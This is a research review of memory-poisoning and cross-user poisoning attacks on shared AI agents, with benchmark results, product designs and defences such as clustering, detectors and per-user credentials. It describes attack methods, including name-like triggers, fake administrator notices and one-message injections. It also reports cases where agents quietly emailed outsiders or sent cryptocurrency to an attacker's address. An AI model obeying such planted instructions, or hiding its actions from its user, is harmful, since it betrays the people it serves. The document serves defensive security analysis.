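Edit distance probably explains much of the fall. It counts every added character, so it penalises long messages heavily. The test question used by Sunil and colleagues has 68 characters, and the shorter of their two sample additions has about 100. A stored record with that addition is about 100 edits away from the doctor's question, even though it contains the question word for word. Two questions of 68 characters or fewer are at most 68 edits apart, even if they have nothing in common, so almost any short record would rank above the attacker's.

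MINJA's last stage is meant to remove this disadvantage. But Sunil and colleagues tested the plain question immediately after the shortened ones, so memory did not yet contain a plain version. The added text may also explain why sending four attack messages instead of two made little difference, since all four still contained it.

Edit distance is a fair choice for this agent because EHRAgent itself uses it, and Dong and colleagues replaced it with embeddings. MINJA worked with all six embedding models they tried, but they did not report a test with edit distance. The fall to 6.67% probably makes the risk look too low for agents that search by meaning, as many newer ones do.

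Correct records seem to help in a second way. When Sunil and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini retrieve ten records instead of three, attack success rose from about 6% to 38%. With six starting records and four attack messages, retrieving ten let the agent see its entire memory, including the false records. Attack success was still lower than the 62% seen with an empty starting memory. When the model saw correct and false examples together, it often followed the correct ones.

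The size of the memory matters less than whether it holds good records about the targeted patient. An attacker who works at the clinic would know which patients came in this morning and have no records yet.

Wang, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested MINJA against much larger memories, each starting with 2,000 ordinary records. With records stored word for word, it succeeded 45% of the time on a personal assistant, 29% on a financial agent and 6% on a medical one. However, by default they planted a single record in a single turn, whereas MINJA relies on planting many. Their version also roughly halved accuracy on ordinary requests for two of the agents, while the original study found an average drop of under 2% on three of its four datasets, so their version may not closely match the original. The results suggest that MINJA is less effective in a large memory, but they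 don't show how much of its success rate an attacker could regain by planting more records.

### Memories that rewrite what they store

EHRAgent saves the whole question and answer. Many newer memory systems instead have a language model pick out the facts worth keeping and reword them. Wang and colleagues tested three of these, and MINJA did badly on all of them: 11–26% on A-Mem, 3–14% on Mem0 and 1–3% on LangMem. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, and the memory system may drop part of the chain or split it into separate facts that aren't retrieved together.

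Wang and colleagues designed MemPoison to survive this rewriting. Like AgentPoison, it uses a trigger phrase, but the attacker needs only to talk to the agent. The attacker words the trigger to look like a name, because models usually copy names exactly when they summarise. The attacker's message links that name to the harmful claim in one statement, so that the memory system keeps the two together. The attacker searches for the trigger much as in AgentPoison, but with their own embedding model.

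MemPoison succeeded 77–95% of the time across the three memory systems and three kinds of agent. But every test request contained the trigger, an odd invented name that a doctor is unlikely to type unprompted. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in a document that the victim asks the agent to read, or basing it on phrases the victim tends to use. The first option also requires an indirect prompt injection, and the second requires some luck or a colleague who knows the victim's habits. MINJA doesn't need an unusual trigger, since the doctor only has to ask about patient A.

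#### Results on models from 2026

Wang and colleagues also ran MemPoison on models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the results depended on the model's role. When a separate memory system decided what to store and the model only answered requests, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 88% on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

In Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant, the same model both answers requests and decides what to remember:

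| Model in Hermes Agent | False record stored | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

Claude resisted the attack mostly at the storing stage. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that once a false record was in memory, the attack worked about 60% of the time on Claude and 86% on GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues attribute Claude's resistance to safety training, but they did not test that separately. If they are right, an operator who pairs a resistant model with a memory system that stores false records more readily may lose much of the protection.

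In the Hermes test, a false personal preference came back in a later session, which shows that a record can last but not that it can cross from one account to another. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) has the same gap. It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but planted its records through outside content read by personal agents. Most of the evidence for MINJA on a pooled memory still comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. However, Dong and colleagues found attack success above 90% on DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, so better reasoning alone had not fixed the problem by then.

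### One message, or several harmless ones

MINJA takes many messages, which an operator might notice. Tian and colleagues designed InjecMEM to need only one. The first part of the message is a long passage that mentions many common subjects within a topic such as health, so that the saved record resembles almost any later question on that topic. The second part is the short computer-generated string described earlier, which pushes the model towards a fixed answer.

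In this attack, the agent retrieved the planted record for 61.4% of first requests on the topic, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty, which is the rate given earlier. Averaged over these three groups of requests, the whole attack succeeded 35.6% of the time. On a second memory system, MemGPT, it succeeded 18.1% of the time.

The string has to match the model closely. Tian and colleagues tuned one on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and it scored 76% on a further-trained copy of that model and 0% on the 3- and 14-billion versions. Tuning on two sizes at once raised the score on the 14-billion version to 64%. A string tuned on Qwen and Mistral models still scored 0% on Llama. Tian and colleagues also say the attack mainly suits systems that keep the original text, because the string has to be retrieved unchanged.

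*MemIncept* instead spreads the attack over several requests that each look harmless. It searches for these requests in two passes. One looks for a set that together leads the agent to the attacker's outcome, and the other keeps each request close in meaning to what the victim will ask. The paper reports success comparable to that of openly malicious records. A reviewer who checks memories one at a time could approve all the resulting records and still end up with a poisoned store.

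### Can the operator detect false records?

Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o two sets of instructions for flagging MINJA's messages. One described the trick of filing one patient's data under another, and the other asked only about potential risk in general.

| Agent and dataset | Flagged with specific instructions | Flagged with general instructions | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged (general) |
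|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP, WebShop | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering, MMLU | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

Dong and colleagues present this as a fundamental limitation of detection. The eICU row looks better than that, since detection caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary requests. The operator of a records assistant could also write instructions specific to that assistant's risks, and would have no reason to expect them to work on a shopping agent.

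Even a 6% false-positive rate is high when attacks are rare, though. Suppose the clinic's assistant saves 1,000 requests a month and ten are malicious. At the eICU rates, the detector would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 59, so roughly one flag in eight would be real. At the MIMIC-III rates, about one flag in 75 would be real, and staff would soon stop reading the flags.

Simple text filters do little better. Wang and colleagues tried discarding records with high perplexity, which are those a language model predicts poorly. The strictest setting cut MINJA's success rate to 4% but left MemPoison's at 40%, and accuracy on ordinary requests fell to 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. When they reworded every record and request instead, MemPoison still succeeded 77–89% of the time.

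Sunil and colleagues instead tried a system that gives each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1. It checks whether the code is safe and relevant, whether the answer is correct, and whether the text matches known patterns of redirection. It stores only high-scoring records and lets their scores decay with age, so that the agent gradually stops using old ones.

The test used 101 attack requests on each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records that reached it, including legitimate ones, so the memory was free of malicious records only because it was empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were malicious.

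A different threshold wouldn't have helped with Gemini. Every accepted record scored 1.0 and every rejected one scored 0.4 or less, so any cutoff between the two gives the same result. The same model answered the requests and did the scoring, so if the agent had accepted the claim that a patient's data had moved, the scorer presumably accepted it for the same reason. The system could even compare answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a hospital wouldn't have.

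Letting trust decay over time has a different weakness. Dong and colleagues point out that the attacker can plant the record just before the victim asks.

Sunil and colleagues propose checking any redirection against a trusted database before storing it. This seems more promising than judging a record by how it sounds, because the clinic's patient index would show whether A's file had moved. The check works only for claims the operator can verify independently, such as a patient's identity, and not for a colleague's claim about how the doctor prefers to count "last year".

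### How common is pooled memory?

MINJA matters in practice only if real products share memory between users. Dong and colleagues call this design common, citing six works and ChatGPT. Five of the six are research papers, two of them about autonomous driving, and the sixth is a blog post about adding memory to a chatbot. These works are reasonable evidence that researchers build agents that reuse past tasks, but weak evidence that companies mix different users' records.

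Dong and colleagues misread the ChatGPT setting mentioned earlier, "Improve the model for everyone". When it is on, OpenAI may use a personal account's chats and remembered information to improve its models. The current version of the help page they cite, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes memory as a way to personalise replies using a person's own chats, files and connected apps.

When OpenAI announced the feature, its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* already said that the company might use memories to improve its models and that users could turn this off. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that it does not train on business customers' content by default. One person's text could still affect strangers through training, but that would be an attack on training data, which NIST treats as a separate capability.

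GitHub, which hosts software projects, pools part of the memory of its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub, Copilot Memory keeps each user's preferences private but shares facts about a repository (a project's code and its history) with everyone who uses the feature there. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that individual subscribers no longer had to switch the feature on.

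The contributors to a repository can be strangers to one another, so GitHub limits who can add to Copilot's shared memory. Copilot creates facts only in response to people with write access to the repository, who can already change its code. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation before using the fact. It deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) explains that, since May, the permission prompt has shown users whether an entry will be visible to all contributors.

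GitHub (2026) tested the citation check by planting false facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the facts in every case. This is encouraging, and Sunil and colleagues recommend the same kind of check. But an attacker would presumably choose a false fact that the code doesn't contradict, or cite code they had written themselves. In projects where colleagues review every code change, write access is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless somebody reviews the memories too.

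Claude Tag, a product for teams that Anthropic launched in June 2026, comes closer to the clinic's situation. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins a company's Slack channels and remembers relevant information from them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, memory from public channels is shared across the whole workspace. A decision recorded in a product-launch channel can inform an answer to someone in a sales channel who has never opened the product-launch channel.

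Anyone in a channel can correct or remove what Claude remembers there. This makes mistakes easy to repair, but a malicious colleague may not need an attack as elaborate as MINJA to change the memory. The colleague would be more likely to be discovered than MINJA's attacker, who works in a private session, because a channel's members can see requests made in it.

Private channels save memories to their own store but also read the workspace's memory. The separate store keeps a private channel's memories from spreading to the rest of the company, but a false memory from a public channel can still reach the private one.

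## Shared conversations

In the clinic's fourth deployment, the doctor, the nurse and the receptionist all talk to the assistant in one channel. Someone who poisons a pooled memory has to write a record that resembles the doctor's future question, or the agent will never retrieve it. This isn't necessary in a channel, because the receptionist's message joins the history as soon as they send it, and the agent reads the history when the doctor asks for something a minute later. While the conversation lasts, a message almost automatically reaches the store, stays there and is retrieved for another user. Whether it does harm then depends mostly on whether the agent follows it.

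The receptionist may also give the agent instructions. They might ask it to put the front desk's phone number on all patient letters from now on, which is sensible and which the doctor would probably want the agent to do. A request to send a copy of every patient letter to an outside address would have the same form. To treat the two requests differently, the agent has to work out who may set which rules for whom, and it can't determine that from the wording of the message.

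### Telling one user from another

*MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term cross-user poisoning for attacks of this kind, in which one user's messages in a shared conversation cause the agent to act wrongly while serving others. The paper contrasts them with indirect prompt injection, where the instructions come from content such as a web page or an email. An agent shouldn't take orders from that content, so a developer can isolate tool outputs and train the model to treat them as data. Models still get this wrong sometimes, but the developer has a rule to enforce. That rule doesn't help with the receptionist and the doctor, because both are users giving instructions.

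In their notation, every message in the history is written (r, u, x, W), for the role, the speaker, the text and any tool calls the agent made. The role r is either "user" or "assistant", and models learn in training to treat these two roles differently from each other and from the operator's system instructions. They get no such training for the speaker u, which is at most a name added to the text.

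In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this to both training and the single "user" role in chat templates. Training on human preferences typically gives each reply one score, which cannot show that a reply was good for one person and bad for another. A conversation format could give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces they tested did. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no model trained on separate roles, so they could not test whether such roles would fix the problem.

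### What MURMUR tested

MURMUR is a test framework that turns single-user tasks into conversations with several users. Patlan and colleagues took simulated office and Slack workspaces from AgentDojo, an existing security test, and an airline's customer service desk from another test, tau-bench. They split the airline tasks between two users. In one task, Anya Garcia wants to know how many suitcases she can take on her flight, but only her travel companion has the confirmation number. The language model GPT-4.1-mini plays the users.

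The attacker is an ordinary user who can send a limited number of messages and cannot edit or delete the history. The attacker writes first, and then the other users do their tasks. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool calls the attacker wanted while serving another user. In one example, a user asked for two more activities in a team-building document. The agent first emailed an outside address, as the attacker had instructed, and then did a good job on the document without mentioning the email.

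There were 111 tasks and 14 attacks. Pairing each task with every attack written for its environment gave 495 combinations.

| Model | Workspace (240) | Slack (105) | Airline (150) | Average | Average with input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.2% | 3% | 47.3% | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.5% | 46.7% | 68.7% | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 69.4% | 43.3% |
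| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 56.3% |

The averages give each environment equal weight, and GPT-4.1-nano's average comes almost entirely from the airline environment. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the bigger models were easier to attack. But better models were not always more vulnerable. GPT-4.1 completed more legitimate tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 in all three environments, yet the attacks worked on it less often.

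The filter in the last column is a classifier from the security company ProtectAI that flags messages resembling prompt injections. Patlan and colleagues calculated the filtered rates by removing the attack texts it flagged. There were only 14 attacks, three of them for the airline, so the filtered rates depend heavily on whether the classifier recognises a few texts. For GPT-4.1, the filter cut attack success from 81.3% to 30% on the airline tasks but only from 45% to 34% in the office workspace.

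Patlan and colleagues ruled out stricter filters that flag any instruction, because people in a shared channel give instructions all the time. Their reasoning seems right, but they did not measure how many ordinary messages such filters would block, or how many ProtectAI's filter blocked.

#### How ordinary were the messages?

The attacker's messages in the benchmark were not very ordinary, though Patlan and colleagues describe them as ordinary-looking. All 14 attacks used the same surrounding text, which was written as an urgent notice from a system administrator, stated a rule for every user and included imitations of messages from other speakers.

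An agent could fall for this text because it loses track of which user wanted what, or because it keeps the users apart but believes that an administrator has set a rule for all of them. A platform that reliably marks where each person's message begins and ends, and who wrote it, would make the false notice less convincing, but the agent might still apply one colleague's request when working for another. MURMUR's success rates don't measure how often a plain request from a named colleague would have worked.

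The simulated users were also unusually easy to fool. Each saw only the messages about their own task, while the agent saw everything, including tool calls hidden from every user. Patlan and colleagues consider this realistic because people ignore conversations that don't concern them. That may be true on a Discord server with thousands of members, but in a channel of three people, the nurse would probably notice an announcement in the administrator's name and ask about it.

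### How far one attack spreads

Patlan and colleagues also ran 103 sessions per model in which five tasks followed a single attack. Adding up their counts for the three environments gives these totals:

| Model | Sessions with at least one task affected | At least four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 44 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 103 | 87 | 66 |

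They report that most successful attacks reached at least four of the five tasks. That is correct overall (159 of 279 sessions), but Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for more than half of those 159. On the two smallest models, most successful attacks reached three tasks or fewer.

They attribute the spread to models losing track of users as more tasks share one history. As evidence, they show that the average number of affected tasks rises with the number of tasks in the session. But this would happen even if the risk to each task stayed the same, because there are more tasks to affect. They also found that GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on harmless tasks when it had more of them at once. In the Slack environment, it completed 76.2% of tasks when given one at a time and 71.4% when given five at a time, a difference of about one task in 21.

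A simpler explanation is that the attack text told the agent to apply the rule to everyone from then on, and the models that were best at following long-standing instructions did so. Operators face the same practical problem under either explanation. The attacker can send one message and leave, and the agent may keep misapplying the rule until someone notices or the message drops out of the history.

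### Is the comparison with prompt injection fair?

Patlan and colleagues compared cross-user poisoning with AgentDojo's standard prompt injections, using the same attacker goals in the office and Slack environments. The standard injections succeeded at most 3.8% of the time on any model. On Claude Sonnet 4 in the Slack environment, they succeeded 1% of the time, while cross-user poisoning succeeded 98% of the time. The researchers conclude that cross-user poisoning exploits a different weakness that existing training does not address.

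This comparison changes both the channel and the wording. The prompt injections arrived through a tool result and used wording that had been public since 2024, which developers could have trained their models to resist, while the poisoning arrived as a user's message in new wording. A fairer test would try both wordings through both channels. If the new wording worked as a user's message but failed in a tool result, the difference would be due to the channel.

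Some evidence suggests that the channel matters. In their earlier paper on fake memories, Patlan and colleagues moved the same core instructions from external data into the agent's memory and found that models followed them far more often. However, that test did not involve a live conversation between users.

The low prompt injection figures also come from fixed attacks, and a real attacker can keep changing the text until something works. Patlan and colleagues themselves call prompt injection an unsolved problem. *Prompt injection*, a documentation page for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their messaging apps, cites success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once attackers adapt. The fixed text probably made the poisoning attack less successful too, because the researchers used the same version on all four models without tuning it to any of them.

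The results show that a model can resist familiar prompt injections almost perfectly and still obey a user's hostile colleague, so an operator can't rely on prompt injection scores when choosing a model for a group. They don't show that a shared channel is dozens of times more dangerous than a web page.

### Separating the conversation by task

The first defence Patlan and colleagues tried was to show the agent less of the conversation. When a user first writes, a small model (GPT-4o-mini) classifies the message as part of an existing task or the start of a new one. The agent then reads only messages and tool results from that user's task group. In the notation used earlier, R(S, u, x) now returns only the part of S that belongs to u's task, instead of all of S for every user.

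They tested this with GPT-4.1:

| Environment | Attack success with clustering | Tasks completed without clustering | Tasks completed with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 0% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 0% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Airline | 0% | 46.7% | 44.1% |

The zeros are not very surprising, because MURMUR's attacker has nothing to do with the victim's task. If the classifier groups users correctly, the attack text never enters the victim's context window, so the agent never has to resist it. Patlan and colleagues point out that clustering does not stop attacks within a group, and they leave attacks aimed at a particular group for future work. An attacker could pretend to be working on the victim's task, or open several accounts to get into several groups.

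The clinic's staff would often belong in the same cluster anyway. If the doctor asks for a follow-up appointment and the receptionist says which slots are free, the agent needs both messages to book it, which puts the receptionist in the doctor's cluster.

Clustering also made the agent worse at some legitimate work. The drop in the Slack environment was about three tasks in 21. Patlan and colleagues attribute it to sorting errors, which can hide information the agent needs. The small improvement in the office workspace may be due to chance or to the agent having less irrelevant text to read. Even correct sorting would be a nuisance for a team that wants an agent to follow the whole conversation, because people often bring up something from one task while working on another.

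### Demonstrations on real agents

Patlan and colleagues also attacked two working products, using only accounts and a Discord server that they controlled. Continua, an agent for group chats, had safeguards against carrying one user's instructions over to another, but the researchers bypassed them. When a second user then asked for a reminder, the agent created one containing the attacker's link.

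The other product was ElizaOS, the framework for cryptocurrency agents that the researchers had already studied. Developers had used it to build bots that managed over $25 million in assets. ElizaOS keeps one history for all the platforms an agent uses, so the agent can recognise people and continue discussions from one platform to another. It blocked many simple injections, and its record of refusing them made it more likely to refuse again, but the researchers got past this protection as well.

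In March 2025, researchers sent an AI agent a Discord message that contained a payment address. They then asked the same agent on X (formerly Twitter) to send 0.001 ETH, a small amount of cryptocurrency, to a different address. The agent sent it to the address from the Discord message instead. A person who used only X could not have seen that message beforehand.

In *MURMUR*, Patlan and colleagues describe this as a transfer of "actual cryptocurrency". The transaction went through, but on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value. On the main network, nobody could have reversed it. The agent's public reply named the wrong address, but the transfer was confirmed about 25 seconds later, so to prevent it the user would have had to read the reply within that time and have some way to stop the payment.

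ElizaOS sent money to whatever address the model chose based on the conversation history, and no other part of the system checked that the address matched the request. A much weaker attack on the model would succeed against a system built this way. A payment tool that required the user to confirm the address could have prevented the loss even with a fully poisoned history.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports similar behaviour among agents on a private Discord server. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine, but other people could also message it. Some agents complied with people who were not their owners, which led to unintended access and uncontrolled use of computing resources. Like the Continua and ElizaOS examples, these are case studies, so they show that such failures can happen on working systems but don't measure how often.

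### Results on models from 2026

The models in MURMUR date from 2025. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, including several from 2026, on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. It has three kinds of simulated office situation:

- **Conflicting instructions.** People with different levels of authority ask for incompatible things. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. The model chooses which instructions to follow and carries them out.
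- **Access control.** The model guards something like a salary database, which the head of human resources may see and an engineer may not. Some users apply pressure or falsely claim to have permission, for up to ten rounds.
- **Scheduling.** The model finds a meeting time for several people who may reveal their availability only when asked.

When instructions conflict, let A be the set the model accepts and V the set it should accept. The selection score is 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|), which falls if the model accepts a wrong instruction or rejects a right one. The table shows three of the 2026 models and, for comparison, GPT-4o-mini from 2024. All scores are out of 100.

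| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting private data | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

Models have become much better at deciding whose instruction takes priority when the ranking is explicit, but they still perform worse when acting for several people than for one. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2 when users agreed to 86.8 when they disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting private data fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, and a persistent colleague in a busy work channel can keep trying for far more than ten rounds.

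#### Does the presence of other people cause the errors?

A model might fail a hard task even with one user, so Yang and colleagues reran some situations with only one speaker, on four slightly older models. For scheduling, they kept the same participants and constraints but had a single organiser do all the talking. Every model's success rate rose, by 15 to 32 percentage points. This is better evidence than MURMUR's that models have trouble keeping track of several people, because the scheduling problem hardly changed.

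The results for access control were more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked more with other people in the conversation, scoring 78.3 for protecting data compared with 89.6 when alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked less with others present, scoring 100 compared with 68.1 alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the legitimate users' presence helped GPT-5.2 follow the policy.

GPT-5.2's score for serving authorised users also fell, from 99.5 when they were alone with it to 60.3 when others were present. The other three models showed smaller drops. A colleague who keeps making suspicious requests could therefore get the doctor's legitimate requests refused, without planting any false rule. A test that counts only harmful actions would miss this cross-user effect.

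Yang and colleagues gave the four models a verified list of users and their authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, but this did not reliably improve accuracy on conflicting instructions. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B, fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not clearly change for the other two. Labeling users may help more in other situations, such as the stored logins discussed earlier.

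#### Attacks on a current product

Muses-Bench doesn't include an attacker who sets a lasting rule that the agent then applies to another user, so its scores can't show whether MURMUR's 84.9% would hold for a newer model. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* is a closer test. It examined Anthropic's agent for Slack, which launched with Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than those in MURMUR. Pluto Security reports that the agent refused prompt injection in every test, including injections sent as Slack messages.

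This is a good sign, and a reason not to assume that MURMUR's rates still hold. But obvious attacks are easier to resist. A colleague could instead give the agent a believable but false team convention, and Claude Tag is designed for people to set conventions for their channel.

### How group-chat products separate people and groups

Companies that put an agent in a group conversation have to decide what information it brings in from each member and what it keeps afterwards. OpenAI's first design for consumers, described in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), let up to 20 people talk to ChatGPT together. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in these chats or create new memories from them. But if someone turned an existing chat into a group chat, ChatGPT copied the earlier messages into it.

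A false claim in such a chat could mislead other members for as long as the chat continued, but memory could not carry it into their private conversations. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users have been unable to create or join group chats since July 9, 2026, although members outside the UK can still write in existing ones for now.

OpenAI's current products for groups are workspace agents, which a team builds once and then uses in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) promotes the agents' memory as a way for them to improve with use. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that an agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack. The agent does not combine the two kinds of memory, so moving it from ChatGPT to Slack changes who can affect whom, even if nobody edits its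 instructions.

The person who sets up the agent can also choose whether it responds to every message in the channel or only to messages that mention it, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains. Responding only to mentions reduces accidental requests, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the doctor from the receptionist, who can still mention the agent.

Claude Tag likewise organises memory by channel rather than by person, and keeps separate notes for one-to-one messages. All channels share a memory that Anthropic calls "workspace notes", and each channel also has its own notes, which the agent reads only in that channel. If a public channel becomes private, the workspace notes it produced stay shared until an administrator deletes them.

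This seems to allow more sharing than Anthropic announced when it launched Claude Tag in June. It said then that memories would stay within the channels that administrators define, so that an agent for the sales team would not pass memories to one for engineers. An administrator relying on that description could overlook the workspace notes.

Once Anthropic's Claude Tag has started a job in a thread, anyone in the thread can redirect it without mentioning the agent again. If the doctor asks for a summary of the week's test results, the nurse can add a missing patient. The receptionist can also tell the agent to leave a patient out, and the agent has to decide whether the doctor would agree.

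When someone asks Microsoft Copilot a question in a Teams group chat, it answers using the documents and chats that person can open. This feature is in public preview. If the answer draws on something that other members can't see, Copilot first shows it privately to the person who asked, who can approve or reject sharing it. This protects confidential information but wouldn't necessarily catch a false answer, because the person is checking whether the others are allowed to see the text and might have no reason to suspect that a colleague's earlier message had influenced it.

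| Product | What it keeps or reads from the group | What it brings from the individual |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group chats (closing) | The conversation, with no new memories | No personal memory |
| OpenAI workspace agents in Slack | One memory per channel | No memory from that person's use in ChatGPT |
| Claude Tag in Slack | Channel notes, past sessions and workspace notes | No notes from direct messages in channels |
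| Copilot in Teams chats | Chats that the person asking can open | That person's own documents and chats |

An agent can also bring a user's private memories into a group chat. *MuPPET* (2026), a privacy benchmark, tests an assistant that belongs to one member of the group. The assistant's context window contains that member's private memories alongside notes about the group, so only the model's judgement stops it from revealing the memories to everyone else. The designs from OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by leaving private memories out of the context window.

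Keeping a separate memory for each channel works somewhat like task clustering with fixed groups. It limits how far a false instruction can spread, and it is more predictable than a classifier because everyone can see who belongs to a channel. Within a channel, the agent still reads everyone's messages together.

For this reason, controls on what the agent can do are important. By default, OpenAI's workspace agents ask for human approval before they send, edit or delete anything through a connected app, but the agent's builder can turn this off. Approval would have given someone a chance to stop the unexplained email in MURMUR's example. In Slack, these agents generally act through a shared account, because Slack cannot pause a job while each person signs in.

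## Shared permissions

An agent that acts in Slack through a shared account presents the same login to every connected app, whichever user is asking. People often conflate whose information the agent sees with whose permissions it uses. Memory and conversation settings determine whose information it sees, while the credentials it presents when it calls a tool determine whose permissions it uses.

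Suppose the receptionist's own login opens appointments and contact details but not test results. The clinic can combine the settings in four ways:

| | Agent uses the service account | Agent uses the login of the person asking |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversations and memories | The receptionist can't see what the doctor asked, but can ask the agent for any test result | The database refuses the receptionist's request |
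| One shared conversation | The receptionist can read results the doctor asked for, and can ask for others | The receptionist can read results the doctor asked for, but can't get others |

A clinic that gives each user a private memory but keeps the shared service account has fixed only the first problem. The receptionist may still be able to use the account's permissions just by asking the agent, without poisoning anything or misleading it.

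The comparison test described earlier would miss some of this. If the receptionist gets the agent to cancel the doctor's appointments, the doctor's next schedule request returns a different result. But if the receptionist only reads a patient's notes, nothing changes for the doctor, so there is no cross-user effect in the strict sense. Operators have to test for this kind of access separately.

### The confused deputy

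The general problem is much older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described a failure from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run:

1. The compiler was in a system directory. The staff gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics.
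2. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing data.

The compiler had the right to change the billing file, though the user it was acting for did not. It held authority from both the user and the company, but the system gave it no way to specify which authority applied to a particular file.

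Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could reject file names in the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

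Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. Users with no right to the billing file have no capability for that file, so they cannot pass one to the compiler.

The clinic's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. Its service account may have been harmless when it could only book appointments. Then the manager adds access to clinical notes so that the assistant can help the doctor, and the receptionist can reach the notes too, although nobody has changed the assistant itself. Hardy makes the same point about the compiler, whose code was correct until the staff gave it the extra permission.

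Let P(v) be everything that person v may do with their own login, and P(s) everything that the service account may do. The most that v can gain by going through the agent is then:

P(s) \ P(v)

A user v stands to gain every permission in P(s) that is not in P(v). P(s) has to include all of P(doctor) for the agent to serve the doctor fully, so the people with the fewest permissions stand to gain the most.

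Unlike Hardy's compiler, a language model can refuse a request. The assistant might question a receptionist's request for a patient's psychiatric notes. But the database receives only a valid login, so it will return the notes if the model queries it for them. The clinic's access rules then depend on the model making the right decision every time.

### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to their messaging apps. It runs on a gateway, a program that links a language model to messaging channels, memory and tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway and warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's delegated authority. It describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

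According to an earlier version of OpenClaw's guidance, separating users' sessions and memories helps privacy but does not give each user separate permissions on the machine.

Shared tools can also undo the separation of memories. By default, an OpenClaw agent running outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can list, read and search every session on its gateway, including other users' transcripts. Unless operators narrow this access, a user in a private conversation may still be able to learn from the agent what someone else discussed with it.

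#### How the wording changed in 2026

OpenClaw's advice about sharing became clearer during 2026. On 21 February, its *Security* (2026) described one gateway shared by "mutually untrusted/adversarial operators" as "not a recommended setup" and advised teams with mixed levels of trust to use separate gateways.

Five days later, the page opened with a warning that the guidance assumed a single-user personal assistant. OpenClaw now said that if several people can message one agent with tools, "each of them can steer that same permission set". But it accepted a company team sharing an agent if everyone was inside the same trust boundary and the agent was used only for business. It said such an agent should have its own machine and accounts, with no connection to anyone's personal accounts.

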